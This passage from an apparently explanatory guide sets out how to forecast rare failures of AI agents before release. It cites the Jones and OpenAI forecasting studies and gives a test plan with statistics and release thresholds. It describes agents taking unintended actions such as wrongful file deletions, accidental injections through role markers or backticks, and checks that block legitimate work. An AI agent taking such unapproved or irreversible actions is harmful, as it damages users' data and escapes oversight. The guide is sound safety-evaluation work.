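A few tasks often account for much of this risk. Suppose one task in 1,000 always causes a fault and the rest never do. If a team runs 100 tasks 30 times each, it makes 3,000 calls but still has about a 90% chance of missing the bad task. Running a wider variety of tasks would improve the odds of finding it, but repeating the same 100 would not.

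Running tasks repeatedly helps to find those that fail occasionally. To predict rarer failures, Jones and colleagues use the riskiest queries in a small test. They convert each query's probability of failure to a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest. They fit a straight line relating these scores to their rarity, and extend it to a larger number of queries. In tests on requests for dangerous information, they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten in 86% of cases.

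The method can forecast a fault that no test has produced, because a team can calculate how likely a particular bad output was from the probabilities the model gives to each token. Without those probabilities, the team has to sample many replies to each query, which takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues tested single queries, not long agent sessions.

### How OpenAI forecasts faults before a release

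In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast a new model's fault rate without artificial test prompts. They pick random points in recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's reply and have the new model write another. Graders with fixed instructions count the faults in these replies. After the release, the same graders count faults in real conversations to check the forecast's accuracy.

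OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. In the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would misuse a browser tool as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one.

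The method can't measure faults rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it examines only one reply at a time. An accidental injection may need several steps, such as a bad summary followed by a deletion, so a team testing an agent should let each session run to the end.

For coding agents, OpenAI used 120,000 employee sessions and had another model imitate the tools. It gave that model the original session, the code repository, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some services. A separate model could then barely tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

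Simulated tools are a poor choice for testing parsers and shells. A model simulating Bash might treat backticks as punctuation, while real Bash would run the command inside them. The test should use the real parser, shell and database in a disposable copy of the system, and simulate only outside services.

### A test plan

1. **Write down what counts as each of the four quantities.** Record the versions of the model, harness, chat template and parser, and don't change them or the scoring rules during the test.
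2. **Draw ordinary tasks at random from recent real requests.** Don't plant attacks, because the aim is to measure accidents. Remove personal data, and note any excluded requests, since the result won't apply to them. Williams and colleagues, for example, had to leave out conversations with attached files.
3. **Test difficult conditions as separate groups.** Include sessions long enough to trigger compaction, and cancel some calls, both alone and in parallel batches. Use text that contains role markers, HTML tags, backticks, quotation marks and code.
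4. **Run each task with and without each check.** Start both runs from the same state, and let irreversible tools only record what they would have done. Count the legitimate tasks that each check blocks as well as the faults it stops.
5. **Check the scoring.** Have people read every flagged session and a random sample of the others. Add known failures to the logs to see how many the detector finds.
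6. **Repeat the test after every model or parser update.** Begin with past failures, which can quickly reveal a serious problem, then run the full test on new tasks.

The difficult groups will be more common in the test than in real use, so the team has to weight each group's failure rate by its share of real sessions. Suppose 2% of real sessions contain tags or code and 5% of those go wrong, while 0.1% of the others do. The overall rate is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.2%. The team should still publish the 5% figure, because a customer who works with code every day will see a failure rate closer to that.

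Paired runs need to be repeated because an agent can act differently each time it does the same task. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) recommends measuring how often a task goes wrong before anyone changes it, and keeps only tasks with no harmful run in five attempts. That screen is useful, but a task that goes wrong 45% of the time would still pass it about one time in 20. With many tasks, the team can look at the pairs whose results differ. If ten tasks fail only without a check and one fails only with it, a split at least that uneven would have about a 1% chance of occurring if the check made no difference.

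An imperfect detector also raises the number of sessions needed. If it finds only half of all faulty sessions, the team needs 598 sessions without a detected fault, instead of 299, to show that the risk is below 1%.

### What result would justify release

The acceptable risk depends on how many sessions the system will run and whether anyone can undo the effects. If the support system handles 20,000 sessions a year, a 1% risk allows up to 200 unintended actions. That may be tolerable if reopening a ticket fixes each one, but not if each one deletes a customer's files.

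For actions that people can easily undo, 299 representative sessions with no unintended action would justify a limited release, provided the checks don't block too much legitimate work. The team should fix any fault and start again with new tasks, since passing the old ones may show only that the fix works on them.

For irreversible actions, testing alone can't provide enough evidence. Limiting the support system to one wrongful deletion a year means keeping the risk to 1 in 20,000 per session. Demonstrating that would take about 60,000 faultless sessions, or three years of normal traffic. The team should release a tool that takes irreversible actions only if ordinary code prevents it from running without a valid approval for the exact action. The team should also test that code separately by sending it bad calls, including invented approvals, wrong account numbers and truncated commands,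 and stop the release if even one gets through.

The team should keep counting by the same rules after the release, and should decide beforehand what results would lead them to withdraw the system. Four unintended actions in the first 100 sessions would be a good reason to withdraw it, because a system with a true risk of 1% per session would produce that many less than 2% of the time.
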